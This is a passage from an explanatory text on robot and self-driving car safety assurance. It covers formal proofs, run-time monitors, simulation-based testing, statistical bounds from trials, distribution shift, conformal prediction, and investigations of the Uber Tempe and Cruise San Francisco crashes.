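Because the theorem uses symbols instead of numbers, engineers can also rearrange it to find a speed limit. For a robot with the same brakes and acceleration and a cycle of 0.05 seconds, Mitsch and colleagues calculate a limit of 2.08 m/s in a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, and 0.85 m/s in a doorway with 0.25 m to spare.

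A second theorem proves passive safety among moving obstacles. Its required distance also includes how far an obstacle could move before the robot stops. The robot in the first example needs up to 0.65 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.04 m in that time, so the required distance rises to 1.45 m.

A robot that never moves would satisfy both theorems, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a robot can reach a waypoint or cross a junction. These proofs need stronger assumptions about other agents. The junction proof assumes that the other vehicle always moves at or above some minimum speed, so it doesn't apply if a van has parked across the robot's path.

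### What breaks the guarantee

Some differences between the model and the real robot only change the numbers. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of their theorem for a robot that knows its position or speed only approximately, or whose brakes may work at reduced strength. For the robot in the example and a stationary obstacle, the formulas give these distances:

| Condition | Distance needed |
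|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.41 m |
| Position estimate wrong by up to 5 cm | 0.46 m |
| Speed reading wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 0.48 m |
| Slippery floor that halves the braking | 0.71 m |
| Control cycle of up to 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1 | 0.77 m |

An engineer who knows these limits in advance can keep the guarantee by leaving more room, but the guarantee no longer holds if a robot set up for 0.41 m is sent onto the slippery floor. In the worst case, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s, not much less than its original speed. The last row matters for any robot whose computer also runs other programs, since a busy processor can delay the controller even when the controller has no fault.

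The formula does not account for other differences between the model and reality. If the lidar misses glass, for example, the controller has no distance to compare with the limit. The model robot only drives forward in the direction it faces, so the theorem does not cover a robot that rolls back down a ramp or slides sideways. The model also treats the robot as a single point. To apply the result, engineers must enlarge every obstacle by the robot's shape, and the guarantee does not cover a load that sticks out beyond that shape. The proof is also about a model of the controller, and a programmer can make a mistake when writing the real one.

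### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A run-time monitor is a small program that compares the robot's behaviour with the model. Mitsch and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a method that derives the monitor's checks from the model by a further proof. At each cycle, the monitor tests whether the model allows the change from the previous measurements to the current ones. If not, it triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping.

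If the example robot's controller commands full braking at 1.0 m/s, the speed should fall to 0.8 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If the wheel sensors report 0.95 m/s instead, the robot is braking at a quarter of the assumed strength, and the monitor can detect this after one cycle. It can also detect a runner moving at 3 m/s when the model's assumed maximum is 1.6 m/s, or a controller that accelerates when the nearest obstacle is too close. The last check is especially useful because it works with any planner, including a neural network that nobody could verify.

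However, a monitor may detect a broken assumption too late. If the robot with the weak brakes needed 1 m to stop but began braking 0.3 m from a wall, it would hit the wall, and the fail-safe action couldn't prevent this because it uses the same weak brakes. A monitor works best when it detects a problem while the robot still has room to respond, for example by testing the brakes at low speed at the start of each shift. It also relies only on the robot's own sensors, so it can't report an obstacle that they all miss.

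### Safe-ROS: a verified stop for an inspection robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) applied formal methods to a four-wheeled robot meant for inspections at nuclear sites. An ordinary navigation program drives the robot, and a separate safety program monitors the lidar readings. They required the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

The safety program is an agent with a single rule. When the entry "too close" appears in its memory, it sends a stop command and adds the entry "stopped". Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent with a model checker, software that explores every state a program can reach and looks for a path that breaks a stated property. They showed that whenever "too close" appears, "stopped" eventually follows.

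This is weaker than the original requirement. The model checker can't express deadlines, so "immediately" became "eventually", and an agent that waited an hour would also pass. The agent also adds the entry "stopped" itself after sending its command, so the entry shows that the command was sent, not that the wheels stopped turning.

A second proof covers the component that passes speed commands to the wheels. If it has received a stop request, it must output zero speed; otherwise, it must pass the command on unchanged. Benjumea and colleagues proved this for a model written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but the robot runs a Python version. The two may behave differently, because the paper describes the running component as resuming normal driving once stop requests cease, whereas the model continues to output zero until a message cancels the request.

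Neither proof covers the lidar, the messages between programs, the brakes or the choice of a 5 cm threshold for "too close". With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot can stop within 5 cm only if it is travelling at less than 0.29 m/s. The published code compares the smallest lidar reading with 0.05 m, but a lidar measures distance from the scanner, not from the edge of the robot. Unless other software converts the readings first, the robot could hit something before a reading counts as "too close".

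Benjumea and colleagues tested these parts instead of proving them. In a simulated waste store, the robot visited three inspection points, and the agent stopped it so often that the team had to adjust the navigation program. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time, but they don't report how many trials they ran. The safety program and the navigation program shared one lidar and one computer, so a single fault could disable both. The team says a final version should separate the two programs, and acknowledges that a stopped robot isn't necessarily in a safe place.

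A simple hardware cut-off could do the same job, as the paper concedes. The approach would be more valuable for a safety program that has to make choices, such as one that guides the robot back to the door, because testing every combination of choices by hand is harder.

### A model checker that plans

*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled robot that uses a model checker to choose its next moves as it drives. The robot normally goes straight ahead. When its lidar detects an obstacle, the software builds a 15-state model of the positions the robot could reach by driving straight and making quarter turns.

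The software then gives the model checker the claim that no sequence of these moves leads safely to open space. If the checker refutes the claim, it returns a counterexample, which is a safe sequence of moves to open space. The robot carries out this sequence as its plan.

The comparison was with a robot that reacted to one obstacle at a time:

| Test | Reacting to one obstacle | Planning with the model checker |
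|---|---|---|
| Leaving a dead end, 45 runs each | 3 collisions | 0 collisions |
| Driving round an enclosure, two 5-minute runs each | 6 collisions | 0 collisions |
| Time stuck in the enclosure's dead end, by run | 89 s and 79 s | 0 s and 0 s |

In the second run with the model checker, the robot approached the dead end three times and spent a total of 12 seconds steering away from it. In the first test, the planner also took significantly shorter paths out of the dead end. The evidence on collisions in that test is weaker. All three collisions happened with the simpler method, but there would be about a one in eight chance of that even if both methods were equally likely to cause a collision. The planner had no collisions in 45 runs, but its true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

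The slowest plan took 21.62 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, which was within the 100-millisecond deadline. In an earlier driving simulation that used a standard model checker, the check itself took only about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and exchanging messages took about three seconds. Chandler and colleagues avoided this delay by building a minimal checker into the robot's program.

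The search stops at the first path that leads to open space and on which every position meets the model's definition of safe, so any plan it returns is safe in the model. The paper also gives informal proofs of two properties of the method. The model assumes that nothing else moves, that the robot turns and drives accurately enough, and that lidar errors stay within a known limit. When obstacles block both sides, the robot turns round and drives back, and the model assumes without checking that the way back is clear. That is reasonable in an empty enclosure, but in a corridor someone may be walking behind the robot.

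### Why random simulation needs so many runs

A simulator can include much that these proofs leave out, such as the complete driving software, camera images and pedestrians who change direction. But each run covers only one case. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, testing and simulation can reveal faults but can't show that there are none.

Even estimating how often a rare failure happens takes many simulated runs. Suppose a robot collides in a fraction *p* of runs, and engineers estimate *p* by counting the collisions in *N* random runs. When *p* is small, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(*pN*). For a typical error of 10%, *pN* must be 100, so the engineers need to observe about 100 collisions. If the robot collides once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of *p*, they would need nearly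 400 million.

At ten seconds each, 100 million runs are almost 32 years of simulated time. A thousand computers, each simulating in real time, would finish in under 12 days, which a large company could afford once. But each change to the robot's software can alter the failure rate, so the company would have to repeat all the runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose a robot collides only if a person steps out in front of it and its sensor misses them on the first reading. If each event happens independently in one run in 1,000, both happen together in one run in a million.

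1. The engineers raise both probabilities to one half. A quarter of the runs now end in a collision.
2. They give each collision a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. In this case it is (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million.
3. They add up the weights of all the collisions and divide by the number of runs. On average the result is ¼ × 4 in a million, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

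With these settings, 300 runs give the same 10% error as 100 million ordinary ones. In general, if *f*(*x*) is the real probability of run *x* and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated collision probability is the average of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over all runs, counting runs that don't end in a collision as zero.

The example is unusually favourable because the engineers knew what causes the collision. When they miss a cause, importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is far too low. Suppose the robot also collides whenever a wheel slips, which happens in one run in 100,000, and nobody thought to make slipping more common. The true collision rate is then about 11 in a million, but 300 runs would almost certainly include no slip, so the engineers would still get an estimate near one in a million, with a small calculated error.

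Researchers have tried to automate the choice of which events to make more common. In a study published in *Nature* in 2023, a group at the University of Michigan trained simulated cars to behave dangerously around an automated car, but only when this affected the chance of a crash. The group then weighted the results to recover realistic crash rates. The group also tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The accuracy of the crash rates still depends on how well the model of ordinary traffic matches real drivers.

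### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system could fail. Researchers developed it for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and later applied it to driverless cars. It treats the simulation as a game against the robot:

1. At every time step, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as an error in a distance reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed.
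2. The simulator moves everything forward by one step, with the robot's own software in control.
3. The search program loses points for each disturbance, and more points the less likely the disturbance is.
4. If the run ends without a collision, the program loses further points according to how far the robot was from one. This directs later attempts towards near misses.
5. The program repeats the game many times and uses reinforcement learning, or a systematic search through the possible choices, to improve its score.

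The penalty in the third step is usually the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the total reflects the probability of the whole sequence. For sensor errors that follow a bell curve, an error of *z* standard deviations adds *z*²/2 more points than no error. Suppose the robot collides if one reading is wrong by 4 standard deviations, or if four readings in a row are each wrong by 1.5. The single large error adds 8 points and the four smaller ones add 4 × 1.125 = 4.5, so the sequence of smaller errors is about 33 times as likely. An engineer who tried only single bad readings would miss the more probable failure.

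The search produces a recording of a specific failure that engineers can replay and correct, but it does not estimate how often the robot fails. A careless definition of failure can also lead the search to unhelpful cases. For example, if any contact counts as a collision, the program may simply make a pedestrian run into a stationary robot. Engineers can prevent this by counting only contacts that happen while the robot is moving.

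### Failures the simulator cannot produce

A search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. If every simulated pole stands behind a kerb, no search will find a crash like the one in the Phoenix alley, where the poles stood level with the road. If simulated laser pulses always reflect from glass, the robot will stop at every glass door in the simulator but may still drive through a real one. Engineers also choose which disturbances to simulate based on what they expect to go wrong, so the search is likely to miss failures they didn't anticipate.

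Defenders of simulation can reply that a search can be useful without finding every failure. The failures it finds injure nobody, and engineers can try to reproduce them on the real robot to see whether they are genuine. When a robot fails in an unexpected way, engineers can add the missing feature to the simulator and then search for variations of that failure. Simulation helped in the Safe-ROS study, where frequent stops in a simulated waste store revealed a problem with the navigation settings before anyone had to rely on them.

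Searching for faults in simulation is worthwhile, but a search that finds none does not show that the robot is safe. A million simulated runs without a collision provide no evidence about a hazard that the simulator can't produce. A formal proof also can't cover hazards that its assumptions exclude, but those assumptions are usually easier to find because someone had to write them down. In a large simulator, many assumptions are hidden in the code for reflections, friction and human behaviour.

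Simulators learned from video could let a search find a wider range of failures. Engineers train a neural network on a large set of recordings until it can generate what a robot's camera would show after each action, so they don't have to program every object by hand. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that it had used its video generator Veo to test policies for a two-armed robot, including in scenes designed to probe their safety. In February 2026, Waymo announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model. The simulator generates lidar readings as well as camera images, and can depict events that Waymo's cars are unlikely to have recorded, such as a tornado.

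A learned simulator makes errors, and a search for failures will tend to exploit them. If the network sometimes makes a pedestrian vanish and reappear in front of the car, adaptive stress testing could report a collision that no real pedestrian could cause. Errors that hide real collisions are more dangerous, such as a gripper passing harmlessly through the edge of a glass. Importance sampling also requires the real-world probability of each event, and an event's frequency in a collection of videos is a poor estimate of this because people are more likely to film and share a tornado than ordinary rain.

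## Physical trials and what they say about new places

In a physical trial, glass lets laser pulses through and floors make wheels slip, whether or not an engineer thought to program these effects. A trial can therefore reveal failures that a simulator can't produce. But every run happens in a particular place with particular people. Readers have to ask how often the robot could still fail under the trial's conditions, and how closely those conditions resemble the ones where it will work.

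### Designing a trial

A team that wants to show that a delivery robot doesn't hit people in a station concourse should write down, before the first run, what counts as a failure (say, any contact while the robot is moving) and what counts as one trial (say, one person crossing its path). It should draw the walking speeds, angles and times of day at random from a list, because testers who choose on the spot may favour cases they know the robot can handle. It should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as it likes the result will overstate the robot's safety.

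Even in a laboratory, a single run is weak evidence, because repeating a set-up doesn't exactly repeat the event. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes a stability test in which a 500-gram steel ball swings from a fixed height into a standing four-legged robot. The feet start in the same place every time, but the controller varies the pose of the body, so the ball hits a slightly different spot.

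### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the robot fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the team can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The highest value it can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

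*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first two rows match Derajić's trials with pedestrians and the filtered runs by Corsi and colleagues. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a robot that hits one person in four. For more than about 30 trials, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the bound. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 4,740 trials in total to bring it back to 0.1%.

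Even 0.1% is a high rate for a busy robot. If it passes 200 people a day, it could hit one every five days.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but runs in the same building are not. Suppose one station in five has a glass door that the robot can't detect. A team that picks one station at random has an 80% chance of missing the problem, even if it makes a thousand runs there. To learn what share of stations is dangerous, the team has to count each station as one trial. If the robot has no failures at three stations, that result is compatible with up to 63% of stations being dangerous, however many runs the team made at each.

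### From 275 million miles to 300 million

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars for RAND, a US research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

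That was the best case, because it assumed no deaths. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths along the way. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

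The mileage has since caught up. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and adds about 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). In late October, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the total above 300 million (新浪汽车, *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里*, 2026).

RAND's test requires 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo can't pass it by distance alone. Waymo's published rates for crashes that cause a serious injury or a death imply about 3 such crashes up to June, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.029 per million, about a seventh of the human benchmark. This is strong evidence for the places and period it covers, though Waymo made the comparison itself.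 A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

The evidence is much thinner for a single city:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes | Highest rate not ruled out, per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
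| All five cities | 271.3 million | About 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record over the distance driven there. Ruling out the human rate in Atlanta would take 13.6 million clean miles.

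### Three service robots in Germany

Few robots have anything like this mileage, so their makers depend on short trials. The benchmark by Memmesheimer and colleagues, the source of the earlier park robot example, shows how much such trials can reveal and what their limits are. The panel agreed on its tests at a workshop in Bonn in December 2023. In 2024 and 2025, it visited each of three robots twice, for a day at a time, first in controlled surroundings and later in public. The robots were the park robot, the sweeper in the underpass, and Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 m tall that recommends books in a library. Pepper stayed attached to its charger throughout, so the collision tests concentrated on the other two.

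For the park robot, the panel built test pieces so that nobody had to stand in its way:

| Test piece | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | 1 m tall and 12 cm wide, narrowing to 4.5 cm at the ground | Low-reflective cloth or denim |
| Squatting five-year-old | Cylinder 50 cm tall and 30 cm wide | Low-reflective cloth or denim |
| Hiking pole | Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm thick | Low-reflective cloth or denim |
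| Leg of a charcoal grill | Pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm thick | Chrome |

The pieces represent hazards that the test objects in existing standards leave out. They are also easy to reproduce, since a round pipe looks the same from every side. But a stationary cylinder can't show how the robot would respond to a child who suddenly runs.

The controlled test took place in Stuttgart on synthetic lawn laid over concrete. The camera usually detected the objects but missed the grill leg in one test. Memmesheimer and colleagues don't state how many times the robot approached each object, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

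The camera was not part of a safety function, so the panel also examined what would happen if the robot drove into someone. They ran the robot at 0.3 metres per second into four measuring devices of different stiffness, which imitate the give of the human body. Each device recorded the force over time. The panel could use the peak forces to estimate how far the robot would press into softer and firmer parts of the body before it stopped. The robot exceeded the acceptable force when it drove faster under remote control.

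The park robot also stopped at once when someone pressed its emergency button. In a closed-off part of the underpass in Ulm, the sweeper passed the same test, stopped in time for a black test cylinder, and halted at the edge of a staircase.

Safety testing ended with the controlled tests, before the robots went out among the public. The panel's reasons are that nobody had changed the robots since those tests and that testing safety in real scenarios was outside the project's scope. The first reason is hard to verify, because the robots were under continuous development and nobody systematically recorded their software versions. The surroundings were different in any case. Nobody tested whether the park robot stops as quickly on wet or sloping grass, whether its bumper works as well on bumpy ground, or whether its camera detects a child against a low sun.

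The cleaning results from the same visits suggest that such differences can matter. In the closed-off part of the underpass, the sweeper removed all ten coffee spills. On its second visit, in the open underpass, it spread the coffee around. In Munich, the park robot couldn't suck up some bottle caps because they were embedded in the grass, a problem that hadn't arisen on the artificial surface in Stuttgart. The robots' stopping may also have changed, and the panel had no measurements to rule this out.

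### When the mix of encounters changes

Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions in which engineers develop or test a system and those in which it is used. Rahaman (2026) notes in *When Environments Shift* that these conditions rarely match. A shift can make a statistical bound useless even if the robot does not change.

Suppose the delivery robot completes 2,995 encounters in the concourse without hitting anyone, which bounds its failure rate at 0.1%. Only 30 of those encounters were with running children. The operator then moves the robot to a street outside a school, where 40% of the people it meets are running children. Thirty clean encounters are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% for running children, so the bound for the new street is 0.4 × 9.5% = 3.8%, which is 38 times the bound for the concourse. If the trial had included no running children, it would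 have set no limit on how often the robot hits them.

The team could do this calculation only because it knew that running children matter and had counted them. It probably did not count polished floors, mirrored pillars or people with umbrellas. A new place can differ in ways that nobody recorded, and no formula can correct for those differences.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeable data

The same difficulty affects conformal prediction, a popular way to put a guaranteed margin around a robot's predictions. Suppose a team records 99 pedestrians and measures the distance between each one's actual position after one second and the position the software predicted. The team takes the 95th smallest error, say 0.61 m. A circle of that radius around the next pedestrian's predicted position will then have a 95% probability of containing that person.

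The argument is short. With the new pedestrian there are 100 errors, and if none are tied, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. In general, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, the chance that the new error is no larger than the *k*th smallest of *N* recorded ones is

*k*/(*N* + 1).

This holds whatever the errors look like and however bad the predictor is, though a bad predictor produces a larger circle. The 95% is an average over many possible sets of recordings. For one set of 99, the true figure is typically within about two percentage points of 95%.

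The argument holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. If the team recorded commuters and the next pedestrian is a child playing tag, the new error is much more likely to be among the largest. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve in each direction and are twice as large at the new site. The 0.61 m circle then contains only 53% of pedestrians, although the software still reports 95%.

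*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists several partial remedies that statisticians have developed. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to recordings that resemble the new site. It requires an estimate of how common each kind of situation is there, and it can't give weight to a kind that nobody recorded. Adaptive conformal inference enlarges the margin after each miss and shrinks it slightly after each success, so the long-run share of misses settles near the target even if conditions keep changing. However, the margin grows only after a miss, which for a robot may be a collision.

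Rahaman generates data for the changed environment with a neural network, then enlarges the margin to allow for the difference between the generated and the real behaviour. The plans were safe under a variety of shifts in a crowd simulator. Using the method in a real street would still require knowing how wrong the network might be.

### People react to the robot

A robot's presence also causes a distribution shift. People who walked straight ahead in the recordings may swerve, stop or come closer once a robot is among them. If the robot becomes more cautious as a result, they may start to step in front of it, and the recordings are out of date again. Both *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) address planning among people or objects that respond to the robot. One way to break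 this cycle is to change the robot's behaviour in small steps and record new data after each one.

In the German trials, most people in the park kept their distance from the robot, though some stopped to watch or photograph it. Many also avoided the sweeper, partly because of the marked area around it. A public trial is therefore less informative than one would expect from its number of visitors. If one passer-by in 50 comes close enough to be in danger, 3,000 passers-by provide only 60 relevant encounters, and 60 encounters without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 4.9%.

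People may also become less cautious as they get used to a robot, and a one-day trial cannot measure that change. A commuter who has passed the same robot every day for a month may walk right in front of it while reading, and children may make a game of forcing it to stop.

### Comparing simulated and real trials

Simulation would be a cheaper substitute for running thousands of trials in the new place if it predicted the real results. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether it does by running the same robot policies in simulation and in the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should validate a simulator with these paired results rather than assume it is accurate because it looks realistic.

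Pairing simulated trials with real ones takes care. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the software lays the simulated starting image over the live camera picture, and a person moves the real objects until the two match. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation *r*, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The Gaussian splatting study found correlations of at least 0.897, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

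*PolaRiS* (2025) is more relevant to new places because it tested policies in scenes they had not encountered in simulation. It used six scenes at two institutions and reports that the simulator ranked the policies accurately. Each policy had 20 real runs per scene, so a measured success rate of 50% has a typical error of 11 percentage points. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared the simulated results of eight policies with their positions on a leaderboard of real trials. The agreement improved when the simulated trials covered more environments and tasks.

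Simulated and real results agree less well for individual trials than for these averages. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) matched 60 real trials with simulated ones and found average correlations of 0.72 in one set of experiments and 0.59 in another. The method uses the paired trials to estimate the simulator's error, then corrects the average of a much larger number of simulated runs. Even with a correlation of 0.59, this could in theory reduce the number of real trials needed by up to 35%, and the study reports a reduction of just over 20%.

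A high correlation between simulated and real results doesn't show that a simulator predicts collision rates accurately. Suppose three policies collide in 2%, 4% and 6% of real runs, and the simulator gives 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. The correlation is 1, but every simulated rate is ten times too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, although its simulator gave slightly higher scores than the real trials. As the paper argues, this bias does little harm when the aim is to choose the better of two policies, but an operator deciding whether a robot may work near people needs the actual rate. The study also took its starting positions from the simulator's own training data, which makes agreement easier. These studies mostly score how well a robot completes a task, not how often it hits something.

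*RobotArena ∞* (2025) could check its simulator against reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, because recreating more of the scenes accurately would have been very difficult. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and a third failed in both. Validating a simulation of a new place likewise requires real trials there for comparison, so simulation can reduce the number of trials needed but can't replace them all.

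### Opening a new site

The best evidence on how a safety record carries over to new places comes from Waymo's five cities, where its rate of crashes with any reported injury ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Using the Phoenix rate of 0.56 to predict the Los Angeles rate would have given a figure 35% too low, which is useful but imprecise. But the vehicles travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). The figures therefore don't show how the cars would perform on an unmapped mountain road, and they can't be applied to a litter-picking robot.

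An operator can justify only a conditional claim about an untested site. In the station example, it might read: "This version of the robot met 2,995 people at five stations, in dry weather, without hitting anyone while it was moving. We expect similar results at the new station if the floor, the lighting, the glass and the mix of people are within the range we tested." Staff can check much of this before the robot starts carrying parcels by measuring its braking distance on the new floor and driving it slowly past every glass door.

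If the new site falls outside that range, the operator can restrict the conditions the robot works in. Outside the school, running children might make up 40% of encounters around the start and end of lessons but only 1% during them. A robot that works only during lessons has the same mix of encounters as in the concourse, so the 0.1% bound applies again, as long as nothing else differs. The operator could also reduce the speed, put visible film on the glass or keep the robot indoors when it rains. Each restriction works only if someone enforces it. A timetable is easy to enforce, but a rule such as "only when few children are about" depends on the same camera that may fail to detect them.

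Staged deployment limits the harm while the operator gathers evidence on site. Suppose an attendant with a stop button accompanies the robot for its first 300 encounters and it makes no mistakes. The bound is then 1%, so even at the worst rate not ruled out, the next 100 encounters would produce one collision on average. If the robot makes no mistakes in those either, the total is 400, the bound falls to 0.75%, and the next stage can have 133 encounters. By adding a third to the total each time, the operator reaches about 3,000 encounters after eight stages. Staging keeps the number of people at risk in proportion to the evidence gathered so far, though it doesn't make that evidence arrive sooner.

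If the attendant stops the robot just before it reaches someone, the log shows no collision, but the intervention should count as a failure unless later analysis shows that the robot would have stopped in time. Kalra and Paddock describe how car developers use this kind of analysis to work out what the vehicle would have done by itself. A software update also weakens the earlier record, because the robot was running a different version during those encounters.

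Waymo starts service in new cities in stages. According to El Español, human drivers first map the streets, and specialists then test the cars before commercial service begins. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* reports that the first public service area there covered nearly 24 square miles, that Waymo admitted riders gradually, and that the state attached operating conditions to its approval.

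Later stages can be much larger. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an expansion within one week in October. It included Los Angeles and the Bay Area, where the cars had already driven tens of millions of miles, but also San Diego, where public service had begun only on 1 September. Experience on neighbouring streets is relevant evidence, but a new district can contain something the old ones lacked, such as the alley in Phoenix with poles level with the road.

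In Las Vegas the vehicle was new as well. Most of the cars there are Ojais, a model with a new generation of Waymo's driving system that the company first offered to the public in 2026. Waymo's cars had driven well over half of the 271.3 million miles before 2026, so most of the record comes from older vehicles in other cities.

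## Watching deployed robots and learning from their failures

A robot deployed in public encounters situations that its trials did not include, and some of them end in a collision or a broken rule. Its makers can learn from such a failure only if they know what caused it. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, its sensors may have missed her, its software may have misjudged where she was going, or its brakes may have been too weak, and each fault needs a different repair.

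### Six questions about an incident

Investigators can go through the safeguards in roughly the order in which they act:

1. Had anyone stated a limit that forbade what the robot did?
2. Did the obstacle model contain the object or condition that mattered?
3. Did the software predict correctly how other people and vehicles would move?
4. Did the robot respond early enough and strongly enough?
5. Did the fallback, such as a stop or a call to a human, make things worse?
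6. If the makers had already repaired this fault, why did it come back?

Several safeguards often fail in the same incident, so answering every question is useful even after finding one fault. The Phoenix utility pole collision falls under the second question, because the software detected the pole but left it off the list of things to avoid. The Santa Monica collision mainly concerns the fourth.

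### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The US transport investigators published their full findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They reconstructed how the software had classified Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

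| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 s | Other object | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 s | Switching between vehicle and other | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

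Herzberg was in the obstacle model for more than five seconds, several times as long as the car needed to stop, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Two position readings a second apart would have shown an object moving sideways at walking pace, without any need to classify it.

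The emergency response also failed, because the software held back braking for one second after it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard, and relied on the operator to act in a real emergency. By a rough calculation that assumes braking at 7 m/s², the car was 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began and needed about 27 m to stop. Immediate full braking would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 miles per hour and the energy to a fifth.

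According to METRO Magazine, the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. The only safeguard left was the operator, who was looking at her phone. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, as Laing reported, and also blamed shortcomings in Uber's safety policies. The policy shortcomings matter more to a designer, because people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that rarely needs their intervention.

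### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped.

The software then misclassified the collision as an impact from the side. It was programmed to clear the traffic lane after a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath. The software did not track her feet and lower legs, although engineers from Exponent, a firm Cruise hired to examine the crash, found that a side camera had them in view throughout.

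The fallback failed because the software moved the car out of the lane without establishing what it had hit. Clearing the lane is sensible after a scrape with another car, but here the woman was under the car, so checking the path for obstacles would not have helped. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after similar collisions.

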